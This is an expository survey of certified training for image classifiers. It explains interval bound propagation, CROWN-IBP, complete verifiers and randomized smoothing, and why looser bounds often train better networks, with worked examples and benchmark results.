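# Randomized smoothing and small-box certified training for neural network classifiers

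## Robustness certificates and why networks are trained for them

A robustness certificate is a proof that an image classifier gives the same, correct answer for every small change to a particular image. Such proofs usually can't be obtained for networks trained in the ordinary way. Certified training methods aim to produce networks whose robustness a computer can prove, while losing as little accuracy as possible. Two families of methods are in wide use. One computes bounds on everything the network could output over a box of possible inputs and trains on those bounds. Recent versions compute them over a much smaller box than the final proof has to cover. The other, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the image many times, takes a majority vote over the network's answers and certifies the vote.

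### Adversarial examples and the allowed region

A classifier takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and returns one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one for each of three colours at each pixel.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that is within a small distance ε of the original input x but receives a different prediction. In the best-known case, noise too faint for a person to notice changes a network's prediction from "panda" to "gibbon". Some alterations are easy to see, such as stickers on a stop sign, but certified training mostly concerns changes that are small by a precise numerical measure.

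That sense depends on a norm, which measures the size of a change. The largest size allowed, ε, is called the perturbation radius. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under this norm, an attacker may change every value by up to ε at the same time, so the allowed region is a box centred on x. At ε = 2/255, each colour value can shift by up to two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value), and its allowed region is a ball centred on x. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over thousands. Changing all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 2/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 0.43.

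### Margin and worst-case loss

The margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. A network is robust at x if the margin stays positive over the whole allowed region, so the question of robustness comes down to the sign of one number:

min over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of margin(x′)

The definition requires correctness as well as stability, so a network that gives the same wrong answer everywhere around x is stable there but not robust.

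Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss L, typically cross-entropy, which rises as the correct class loses ground to the others. To train for robustness one replaces the loss at x by the worst-case loss, the largest value it takes anywhere in the region:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here y is the correct label. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, credit Aleksander Madry and colleagues with introducing this min-max problem in 2018. The outer minimization is ordinary training. The inner maximum is hard to compute because the loss of a deep network has many peaks over the region, and no practical method is sure to find the highest. It has to be approximated from below or above.

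An attack approximates the worst-case loss from below. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the box, often a random one, and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any value that has left the box to its edge, and repeats. The final loss cannot exceed the worst case, because the final point is an allowed input. Training on such points is called adversarial training. The argument for it is empirical: Madry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points and kept reaching similar losses, which suggested that these were close to the highest possible. This does not rule out a higher loss at points that gradient steps rarely reach. Anderson and colleagues say that researchers turned to proofs because new attacks kept defeating published defences.

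A bound approximates the inner maximum from above. Instead of searching the region for a bad point, the program computes a relaxation, a simpler set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce over the region, and reads off the smallest score differences between the correct class and its rivals that occur in that set. The true differences can only be larger. Cross-entropy depends only on these differences and rises when any of them shrinks, so evaluating it on the pessimistic values gives an upper limit:

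loss at the attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss at the bound

Certified training in its original form minimises the right-hand side. When all the pessimistic differences are positive, the network is provably robust at that image, so the training objective and the proof use the same calculation. However, a loose bound penalises the network for outputs it could never produce, and networks trained this way tend to lose accuracy on ordinary images.

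### Why resisting attacks is not enough

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images less than certified training does, but the resulting network can be very hard to certify. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) give an example in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that tunes the main box-based methods alike. They trained a network with PGD at ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. It classified 88.67% of the unperturbed test images correctly, and 72.41% under a strong battery of attacks. They then tried to certify it, allowing 1,000 seconds per image, and certified none of the first ten.

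Zero successes out of ten images is compatible with a true success rate as high as one in four. At 1,000 seconds per image, the full test set of 10,000 would take up to 116 days, which explains the small sample. The failures also don't show that the ten images have adversarial examples. Judging by the overall figure, most of them probably withstood the attacks, but none could be proved robust in the time allowed.

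*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), the report on this year's contest for verification programs, includes a network with the same basic architecture as the previous one, but trained for certification. It was trained for the same dataset and radius with a loss that combines an attack and a bound. It has 83.54% accuracy on unperturbed images, and a verifier proved it correct and robust on 66.04% of the test set, again with 1,000 seconds per image. The two networks differ by about five points in ordinary accuracy, but almost nothing could be proved about the first.

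On harder data, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy has been far larger. De Palma and colleagues cite a network that withstood attacks on 57.70% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at ε = 4/255. The best certified result they could compare it with was 9.54%, at a quarter of that radius and on downscaled images.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

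A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network, here robustness at one image. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu et al., 2019) sorts methods by what they can establish. An attack can only show that a property is false, by finding a counterexample. An incomplete verifier can prove some true properties but will miss others because its relaxation is too loose. A complete verifier can prove or disprove every property if it has enough time.

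Enough time may be very long. Most of the networks in question use the ReLU, a unit that returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU is therefore either on or off, and within any fixed pattern of on and off the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that no clever shortcut is likely to avoid this growth in general. They showed how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a classic hard problem, into a question about a ReLU network. In 3-SAT one has a list of clauses, each of which is an "or" of three true-or-false statements, and must decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then the small network

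y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

outputs 1 if at least one of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. Build one of these for each clause, add up their outputs, and ask whether any input makes the total equal the number of clauses. Additional ReLUs force the inputs, which could otherwise take any value between 0 and 1, to stay close to one end or the other. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would thus solve every 3-SAT problem fast, which few computer scientists believe possible. In technical terms, exact verification is NP-hard.

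This result concerns the worst case, and Katz and colleagues themselves noted that performance in practice can be quite reasonable. Certified training relies on this difference, since a verifier does not need to be fast on every network if training can produce networks on which it is fast.

Most current complete verifiers use branch and bound. The program first uses an incomplete verifier to compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. A positive bound proves robustness, and an attack that finds an input with a negative margin disproves it. If neither happens, the program splits the problem in two, usually by assuming that one ReLU is on in one half and off in the other, and bounds each half separately. The extra assumption tightens the bounds. The program discards any part whose bound is positive and keeps splitting the rest.

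A toy network from Bunel and colleagues makes the gain visible. It has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and the output

y = −max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

The task is to prove that y is always greater than −5. Taken separately, each ReLU can reach 4, which gives a lower bound of −8, too low to prove the claim. Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ completes the proof. If the sum is positive or zero, the second ReLU returns zero and y is at least −4. If the sum is negative, the first ReLU returns zero and y is again above −5.

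Only ReLUs that are on for some inputs in the allowed region and off for others need splitting, and their number largely determines how hard a network is to verify. This helps explain the failure with the PGD-trained network. Mao and colleagues sampled inputs around test images of handwritten digits and estimated that a network trained purely on interval bounds had about a third as many of these ReLUs as one trained with a refined form of adversarial training.

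Proofs still take a lot of computation, even for networks trained to make them easier. With a time limit, even a complete verifier leaves some cases undecided in practice, though its bounds are very good. The strongest tools in the 2026 competition combine branch and bound with fast bound computation on graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks of certifiably trained networks, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It timed out on 14.33% of the checks for one wide CIFAR-10 network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, likewise describe the hardest cases as often infeasible within a reasonable budget.

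### Certain and nearly certain certificates

Certificates from box-based methods are deterministic. If the verifier is sound, no input in the region changes the prediction.

Randomized smoothing certifies a smoothed classifier built from an ordinary network, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often when random noise is added to the image. A theorem converts the frequencies of the classes under noise into a distance from the image within which the smoothed classifier's output cannot change. Anderson and colleagues call this guarantee deterministic, which is true when the frequencies are exact. Nobody can calculate them exactly for a deep network, so practitioners estimate them by running the base classifier on many noisy copies of the image. An unlucky sample can produce a false certificate, so practitioners fix a failure probability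 η in advance, and the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − η. With η = 0.001, one should expect at most ten false certificates in 10,000 images.

Smoothing's certificates carry that small doubt, but computing them requires only the network's outputs, so smoothing could certify ImageNet models that the verifiers of the time could not handle.

### Accuracies and standard test settings

Researchers in this field report three percentages of a test set. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within the stated radius changes the prediction. The share of images on which the network is truly robust lies between adversarial and certified accuracy,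 because attacks miss some adversarial examples and verifiers fail to prove robustness for some robust images. For the PGD-trained network above, that share is between nearly zero and 72.41%.

Most papers on box-based training use the same few settings. The last column gives the natural accuracy that Mao and colleagues obtained with ordinary training, as a baseline for measuring how much accuracy robust training loses.

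| Dataset | Images | ℓ∞ radii | Natural accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.1 and 0.3 | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | 2/255 and 8/255 | 91.27% |
| TinyImageNet | Colour photographs, 64 × 64 pixels, 200 classes | 1/255 | 47.96% |

The radii on MNIST are large because the digits are nearly black and white, so they stay legible even when every pixel changes by 0.3. The usual network, CNN7, has seven convolutional and linear layers, with normalisation and a ReLU after each layer except the last. It has more than ten million parameters, which is small for a modern image model.

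Work on smoothing mostly uses CIFAR-10 and the full 1,000-class ImageNet, and measures perturbations in the ℓ2 norm, where 1 is a typical radius. Smoothing and small-box training are seldom evaluated on the same test, and Mao and colleagues point out a geometric reason. Within an ℓ2 ball of radius 1, an attacker can change any single pixel to any value in its range, so the smallest box around the ball contains every possible image, and a bound over that box is useless.

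## Bounding a network's output over a box of inputs

The simplest relaxation is a box. The program keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and computes each layer's bounds using only the previous layer's bounds, so the method is fast but its bounds are loose. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, which analyses computer programs by running them on sets of values instead of single values. In 2018 Matthew Mirman and colleagues made this kind of analysis differentiable, so that gradient descent could train a network on the resulting bounds. Their system, DiffAI, offered several shapes of set, including the box, and *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) extended it to a 34-layer network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues used only the box, with a better loss and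 training schedule, and outperformed more elaborate methods on most benchmarks. Their name for the method, interval bound propagation (IBP), is now the usual one.

### From the input box to the loss

It is convenient to describe a box by its centre c and its radius r, with one entry of each for every neuron. At the input, c is the image and every entry of r is ε. A linear layer (convolutions included) computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. It turns the box into a new one with

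centre Wc + b and radius |W|r

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. To see why, take a single output neuron. If input j can move by at most r_j, it can move the output by at most |w_j|r_j. In the worst case all the inputs push the output the same way, and the movements add up to that neuron's entry of |W|r. Some corner of the input box achieves this, so for one neuron after one linear layer the interval is exact.

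A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of the interval [l, u] gives the output interval [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The program then computes the centre and radius of this new interval for the next layer. Bounding the whole network's output takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

At the output, the program needs a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each rival. Gowal and colleagues compute it by subtracting the rival's row of the last weight matrix from the correct class's row, then passing the box through the resulting single row. This gives a better bound than subtracting the rival's upper bound from the correct class's lower bound. For example, suppose the correct class scores h + 1 and a rival scores h, where h lies in [0, 2]. The separate intervals, [1, 3] and [0, 2], allow a lead as low as −1, but subtracting the formulas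 first shows that the lead is always 1.

Call the resulting lower bound on the lead over class j m_j. The smallest m_j is the bound on the margin. For training, the bounds go into the cross-entropy loss:

loss = ln(1 + sum over rivals j of exp(−lead_j))

At any allowed input, each true lead is at least m_j, so each term exp(−lead_j) is at most exp(−m_j). The bound loss, ln(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)), is therefore never below the worst-case loss. It can be larger even when each m_j is exact, because different rivals may come closest at different inputs, while the formula treats those inputs as the same. Gradient descent can minimise this loss, since the bounds m_j are computed using sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs.

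### A robust network that intervals fail to certify

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1], two hidden neurons and one rival class:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

margin = 3 − h₁ − h₂

The input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). Both sums have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so both lie in [−2, 2], and the ReLUs turn these intervals into [0, 2]. The box for (h₁, h₂) thus has centre (1, 1) and radius (1, 1). After the last layer, the margin has centre 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and radius 2, so it lies in [−1, 3]. The proof fails because the lower bound is negative.

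Yet the network is robust. When both ReLUs are on, h₁ + h₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2, and when both are off it is 0. The true minimum of the margin is therefore 1, attained whenever x₁ = 1.

The error arises between the layers, because a box can't represent the dependence between h₁ and h₂. Each interval is exact, but h₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), where h₂ is 0, and h₂ reaches 2 only at (1, −1), where h₁ is 0. The box still includes the corner (2, 2), which no input produces, and that corner gives the bound of −1. In training, it would make the loss much larger. The loss is 0.05 at the centre of the input box and 0.31 at the true worst case, but 1.31 when computed from the interval bound.

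Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give a formula for the error in networks without ReLUs. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single matrix W₂W₁, so the exact output radius is |W₂W₁|ε. Bounding layer by layer gives |W₂||W₁|ε, which can be larger because contributions with opposite signs can cancel in W₂W₁ but not after taking absolute values. Without its ReLUs, the example network has a margin of 3 − 2x₁. The input x₂ cancels out and the exact radius is 2, while the layer-by-layer radius is 4. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the exact radius to the layer-by-layer radius the tightness, which is one half here. They prove that in linear networks with random initial weights, the tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

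### Making the training work

At the start of training, then, the bounds of a deep network are almost meaningless. Training on them directly often diverges, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. The remedy of Gowal and colleagues is to begin with an easy problem and make it harder. They minimise

κ · (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) · (bound loss at radius ε)

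and change both parameters during training. The radius ε starts at 0, where the box is a single point and the two losses are equal, and slowly rises to its target. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2, so that the network first learns to classify. Their experiments showed the gradual increase of ε to be necessary. The two-neuron example suggests why it helps. With inputs in [−ε, ε] the interval bound on its margin is 3 − 4ε, which is positive for any ε below 0.75, so a network can satisfy the bound at a small radius long before it can at the full one.

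Each pass over the data (an epoch) takes little time with IBP. For a small network on MNIST, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for IBP, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for a method based on tighter linear bounds. However, raising ε slowly enough took many epochs, and the best results on CIFAR-10 needed 2,000 to 3,200.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced the slow start to two causes. One is the choice of initial weights. A neuron with n inputs adds up n terms, and in an ordinary forward pass positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the total grows only like √n. The standard schemes therefore use weights of a size around 1/√n. But interval widths are all positive and add up without cancelling. On average, a layer and the ReLU before it multiply the width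 by

(n/2) · (average size of a weight)

For Xavier initialisation, a common default, this factor is √n/4, which is 6 for a convolutional layer with 576 inputs per neuron and 45 for the large fully connected layer of CNN7. The factors for all of CNN7's hidden layers multiply together, so the intervals widen more than a hundred thousand times. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

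The other cause is that IBP training switches neurons off. A ReLU that is off over the whole box outputs exactly zero, so its interval has no width, whereas one that is on over the whole box passes its full width to the next layer. Turning neurons off is therefore an easy way to tighten the bounds, but a network with too many dead neurons classifies badly. Batch normalisation counteracts this by shifting and rescaling the inputs of each ReLU to a stable mean and variance, which keeps the intervals centred nearer to zero. Earlier work used it in only some layers. Shi and colleagues put it after every layer except the last and took the mean and variance from unperturbed images.

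They also add two penalties while ε is rising. One applies when a layer's average interval is more than twice as wide as the input's. The other applies when active and inactive neurons differ by more than a factor of two in their influence on a layer's mean or variance. Both shrink to zero as ε reaches its target, and the network then trains on the bound loss alone.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 160 epochs, plain IBP without batch normalisation certified 30.57% of test images on average. Full batch normalisation raised this to 32.99%, and the complete recipe raised it to 34.42%. The new initialisation helped only when combined with the penalties. The gain is modest, but training took under three hours on one graphics card, about a twentieth of the computation used for the comparable earlier result. Mao and colleagues note that later IBP-based methods have all adopted these techniques.

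### Linear bounds for the last step

CROWN-IBP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, recovers some of what the box loses. It first runs IBP to get an interval for every hidden neuron. It then computes the bound on the margin again, working backwards from the output and replacing each ReLU with straight lines. If the interval [l, u] of a ReLU's input z contains zero, the ReLU's output lies below the line that joins its values at the two ends,

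ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

and above a line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. A ReLU that is always on or always off is already linear and needs no approximation. For each neuron, the program uses the upper line where the neuron lowers the margin and the lower line where it raises it. Layer by layer, this turns the bound into one linear function of the input pixels, whose minimum over a box is easy to find.

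In the two-neuron example both ReLU inputs lie in [−2, 2], so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both neurons gives

margin ≥ 3 − ((x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1) − ((x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1) = 1 − x₁

The input x₂ now cancels, as it does in the real network, because the lines keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. The lower bound rises from −1 to 0. That is still just short of a proof, but at slightly smaller radii the proof succeeds:

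| | Margin at least | At ε = 1 | Proves robustness for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3 − 4ε | −1 | ε below 0.75 |
| CROWN-IBP | 3 − 3ε | 0 | ε below 1 |
| True minimum | 3 − 2ε | 1 | ε below 1.5 |

The full CROWN method also runs this backward calculation for every hidden neuron, which is too slow for training large networks. Using intervals in the hidden layers limits the calculation to the leads over the rival classes, which takes roughly one pass through the network per class. A later refinement, loss fusion, bounds the loss directly, so the number of passes no longer grows with the number of classes.

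Zhang and colleagues train on a weighted average of the two bounds, with weight β on the linear bound and 1 − β on the interval bound. An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. They usually lower β from 1 to 0 while ε rises, so the linear bounds only stabilise the early phase and training ends as pure IBP. Keeping tighter bounds to the end usually produces worse networks because they make optimisation harder. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is an exception, where they held β at 1 and certified 53.97% of test images, against 44.12% for the earlier IBP network.

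In their results, keeping some clean loss in training gave higher natural accuracy but lower certified accuracy. At 8/255, a CROWN-IBP network trained with no clean loss had 45.98% natural and 33.06% certified accuracy. When κ fell from 1 to 1/2 instead, the network had 54.53% natural and 30.45% certified accuracy.

### What interval training does to a network

IBP's bounds are loose at the start, but they become useful because training changes the network until the bounds fit it. Gowal and colleagues checked their trained networks with both intervals and a near-exact solver. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the solver certified 91.95% of images and intervals alone certified 91.79%. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where the solver certified 50.02% and intervals alone certified 44.12%.

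IBP training fits a network to interval bounds specifically. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network with IBP for the same MNIST radius and could certify 89.32% of images with intervals, but only 34.74% with CROWN, which is normally much tighter. This can happen partly because neither relaxation contains the other. CROWN's lower line αz falls below zero when z is negative, whereas the interval lower bound on a ReLU's output is always at least zero.

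Part of the change is in the number of unstable ReLUs, which a verifier may have to split because their input intervals contain zero. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, counted these in CIFAR-10 networks trained for 2/255. On average, 1.18% of ReLUs were unstable in the IBP network, against 65.5% in one trained with PGD attacks. The PGD figure overstates how many ReLUs actually switch between on and off, because intervals are very loose for such a network. The IBP network also had fewer ReLUs on for unperturbed images, 26.2% compared with 36.5% for the PGD network.

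Sparse activation is not always harmful. On MNIST at the small radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that two newer box-based methods switched off more neurons than IBP did and had better natural and certified accuracy. At 0.3, the same methods kept more neurons active than IBP did. Mao and colleagues suggest that good performance depends on keeping as many neurons active as the task needs.

The weights change as well. For two linear layers, Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that intervals are exact for every input box only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all paths through the hidden layer push the output in the same direction. The two-neuron example violates this condition because raising x₂ lowers the margin through h₁ and raises it through h₂. If all the weights are nonzero and the combined matrix is d × d, the condition lets one choose only 2d − 1 of its d² signs freely,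 or 19 of 100 when d is 10. They also measured tightness around individual images in ReLU networks. IBP training brought the intervals close to exact, while methods that don't use intervals barely raised the tightness. Wider networks partly make up for the lost freedom, and in their experiments widening improved certified accuracy but adding layers did not.

Restricting a network in this way lowers its natural accuracy, because it can't fit the data as well. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the 2021 recipe of Shi and colleagues reached 66.84% natural and 52.85% certified accuracy. Ordinary training achieves a natural accuracy about 24 percentage points higher. A stronger verifier would probably not have helped much, since Müller and colleagues found little difference between verifiers on IBP-trained networks. Pure IBP was not the best choice at this radius even in 2021. Shi and colleagues cite 56.39%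 certified accuracy for a slower version of CROWN-IBP that keeps its linear bounds throughout, and careful re-tuning later raised IBP's certified accuracy by about three points. At 8/255, the best network of Shi and colleagues reached 48.94% natural and 34.97% certified accuracy.

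## Why looser bounds give better training

On a fixed network, a tighter relaxation certifies more images. But training on tighter bounds often gives lower natural and certified accuracy than training on plain intervals. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations for both certification and training. First they took a normally trained MNIST network, plotted the share of images that each relaxation certified against the radius, and used the area under the curve to measure tightness. Then they trained new networks on each relaxation's bounds and certified them with the same relaxation.

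The tested methods were IBP, CROWN, CROWN-IBP (with its linear bounds kept throughout training), DeepZ and hBox. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. hBox uses intervals for unstable ReLUs but tracks exact linear relations everywhere else.

| Relaxation | Tightness on the ordinary network | Certified after training, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified after training, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
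|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) certified all the networks in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* with one complete verifier and saw the same pattern, so the choice of verifier does not explain it. On MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3, a small network trained with IBP had 91.02% natural and 77.23% certified accuracy, against 85.70% and 66.69% for one trained with CROWN.

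The result for hBox is especially odd because its bounds are never looser than interval bounds. With the weights from IBP training, hBox would certify at least 86.8% of the images. Better weights for hBox therefore exist, but training on hBox bounds does not reach them.

At small radii, however, training with tight relaxations often gives higher certified accuracy. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network at several radii. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP certified 49.85% of test images and IBP certified 44.61%. At 8/255, IBP did better, certifying 29.05% compared with 24.63% for CROWN-IBP.

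### Bounds that jump

Jovanović and colleagues explain the paradox by how the bound behaves as the network's weights change. A relaxation is continuous if a tiny change in the weights never makes the bound jump. A network with one weight w shows how CROWN violates this:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1]

For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest possible output is 1, and intervals give exactly this value. CROWN needs a line that lies below the ReLU over its input range, [w − 1, w + 1]. If this range extends further below zero than above it, CROWN uses the flat line 0. If it extends further above, CROWN uses the line x + w, which then fits more closely on average. The bound is therefore 1 for w ≤ 0, but for w just above 0 the line x + w falls to w − 1 and the bound is w. As w rises past zero, the bound drops from 1 to 0 although the network has hardly changed.

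Gradient descent relies on the local slope, which does not reflect the jump. Just to the right of zero, the slope is 1, so a step to raise the bound increases w and moves it away from a much better value slightly to the left.

hBox jumps for a different reason. Let h₁ and h₂ both equal ReLU(x + w), so that h₂ − h₁ is always zero. While w is below 1 the ReLUs are unstable, hBox treats them as separate intervals, and its lower bound on the difference is −(1 + w). At w = 1 both ReLUs become always on, hBox can use the exact relation, and the bound leaps from −2 to 0. This jump is an improvement, but the slope before it points the other way. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the bounds of IBP and DeepZ never jump.

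DeepZ has another fault, high sensitivity. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and write the output bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. They define sensitivity as the highest degree these polynomials can reach. For IBP and hBox it is 1, so the bound is piecewise linear in δ. In DeepZ and CROWN, the upper line over a ReLU has slope u/(u − l), where l and u both depend on δ. The next linear layer adds many such fractions with different denominators, which multiplies the degree. For three linear layers with 100 neurons each, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 60,000. High-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck, though the actual degree may be lower than this limit and the actual roughness depends on the coefficients.

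Among the five relaxations, only IBP is both continuous and insensitive. That explains why it comes first, but not the order of the others, since hBox was second on MNIST and last on CIFAR-10. A more controlled experiment shows that tighter bounds help, but frequent jumps can outweigh the benefit. Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval in IBP by a fixed amount before each ReLU, which lowered certified accuracy on MNIST to 80.0%. They then tightened the bounds by replacing the fixed amount with one that jumps up and down as the bounds change but never exceeds the original amount. With few jumps, certified accuracy rose to 81.8%. With jumps a thousand times as frequent, it fell to 57.0% on average, and results varied widely between runs.

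Attempts to repair the tight relaxations directly did not produce a version that beat IBP. For example, fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1 removes the switch at w = 0 but creates a new jump where a ReLU turns off.

### Smoothness of the loss

Lee and colleagues reached a similar explanation by following the loss during training. While ε was small, DeepZ (which they call CAP) and CROWN-IBP had lower losses than IBP, as their tighter bounds would suggest. By the time ε reached 8/255, IBP had the lower loss. The losses of the two tighter methods also varied much more than IBP's along each gradient step, and their gradients changed direction more from one step to the next.

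Their theory traces this to the linear function that a relaxation uses as its final bound. For an upper bound g·x + b, the worst case over the box around x is

g·x + ε‖g‖₁ + b

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. The vector g depends on the weights, so it shifts at every training step. Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how much the loss gradient can change in one step. Two of its terms depend on how fast g changes, and one of those grows in proportion to ε. For IBP, g is always zero and both terms vanish. This fits the observation that tight relaxations have trouble mainly at large radii.

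Lee and colleagues tested the idea with a variant of CROWN-IBP that adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by one gradient step for each image. The step tightens the bound and drives many slopes to zero, which makes the loss smoother. The variant certified 30.30% at 8/255, slightly more than IBP, and 50.58% at 2/255, slightly more than CROWN-IBP. With a deeper network it reached 31.56% at 8/255, still below the 33.06% of the usual CROWN-IBP schedule. They attribute that schedule's success to the smoother interval loss it phases in.

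### Networks that fit their boxes

The tightness scores above come from a network that was not trained for intervals, and such training changes the results. Mao and colleagues measure how well a network fits intervals by its propagation tightness, the ratio of exact to interval width, which is 1 when intervals are exact.

For two linear layers with random weights and d hidden neurons, the ratio of the true range to the interval width is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 when d is 500. With six such layers, it is below 0.0002. Rescaling the initial weights does not change this ratio because it stretches the true range and the interval equally. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues therefore stops the intervals from exploding but does not make them more accurate.

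Mao and colleagues computed the ratio for a ReLU network in a vanishingly small box around an image, where the pattern of active neurons is fixed and the network is linear. For small MNIST networks, the result was within 0.5% of the true ratio at radii up to 0.05. They then compared training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. The methods included COLT, which attacks points inside relaxations of the hidden layers, and IBP-R, which adds a weak interval penalty to adversarial training. The accuracies for these two came from earlier papers.

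| Training method | Propagation tightness, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Propagation tightness, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | – | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| Small boxes around attacks | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

This resolves part of the paradox, since a tighter relaxation can only slightly improve the bounds on an IBP-trained network. But at 2/255, that network had a natural accuracy of only 63.0%, compared with 81.2% for the PGD-trained network. High propagation tightness is also unnecessary at this radius, since the network with the highest certified accuracy had a tightness of only 0.033. At 8/255, the networks with high tightness did best. Mao and colleagues found that propagation tightness depends largely on the size of the box used in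 training, regardless of the radius being certified.

These results also matter for choosing an architecture. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. It also rose with width, with diminishing returns, up to 16 times the usual width. The gains on test images were small. Doubling the width of CNN7 raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255 and lowered it slightly at 8/255.

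A theoretical analysis suggests why narrow layers are a problem. Suppose the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a much larger input space. A linear layer with k neurons can compress every data point, and a second linear layer can restore it perfectly. But a box passed through both layers grows by a factor roughly proportional to √k when its range is computed exactly, and to k with interval bounds propagated layer by layer. A layer as wide as the input could pass the box on unchanged.

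### Averaging the loss over nearby weights

If jumps and roughness are what hold tight relaxations back, smoothing the loss should make them trainable. Balauca and colleagues tried this with Gaussian Loss Smoothing, which replaces the loss L at weights θ with an average over randomly shifted weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + z), where every entry of z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

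The noise perturbs the weights rather than the image, and only during training, unlike in randomized smoothing. The finished network is an ordinary one with deterministic certificates.

Balauca and colleagues prove that the averaged loss has no jumps and shallower local minima. In the one-weight example, a little noise turns the jump at w = 0 into a steep slope, with a value of about one half in the middle. Too much noise flattens the loss until its useful minima disappear as well.

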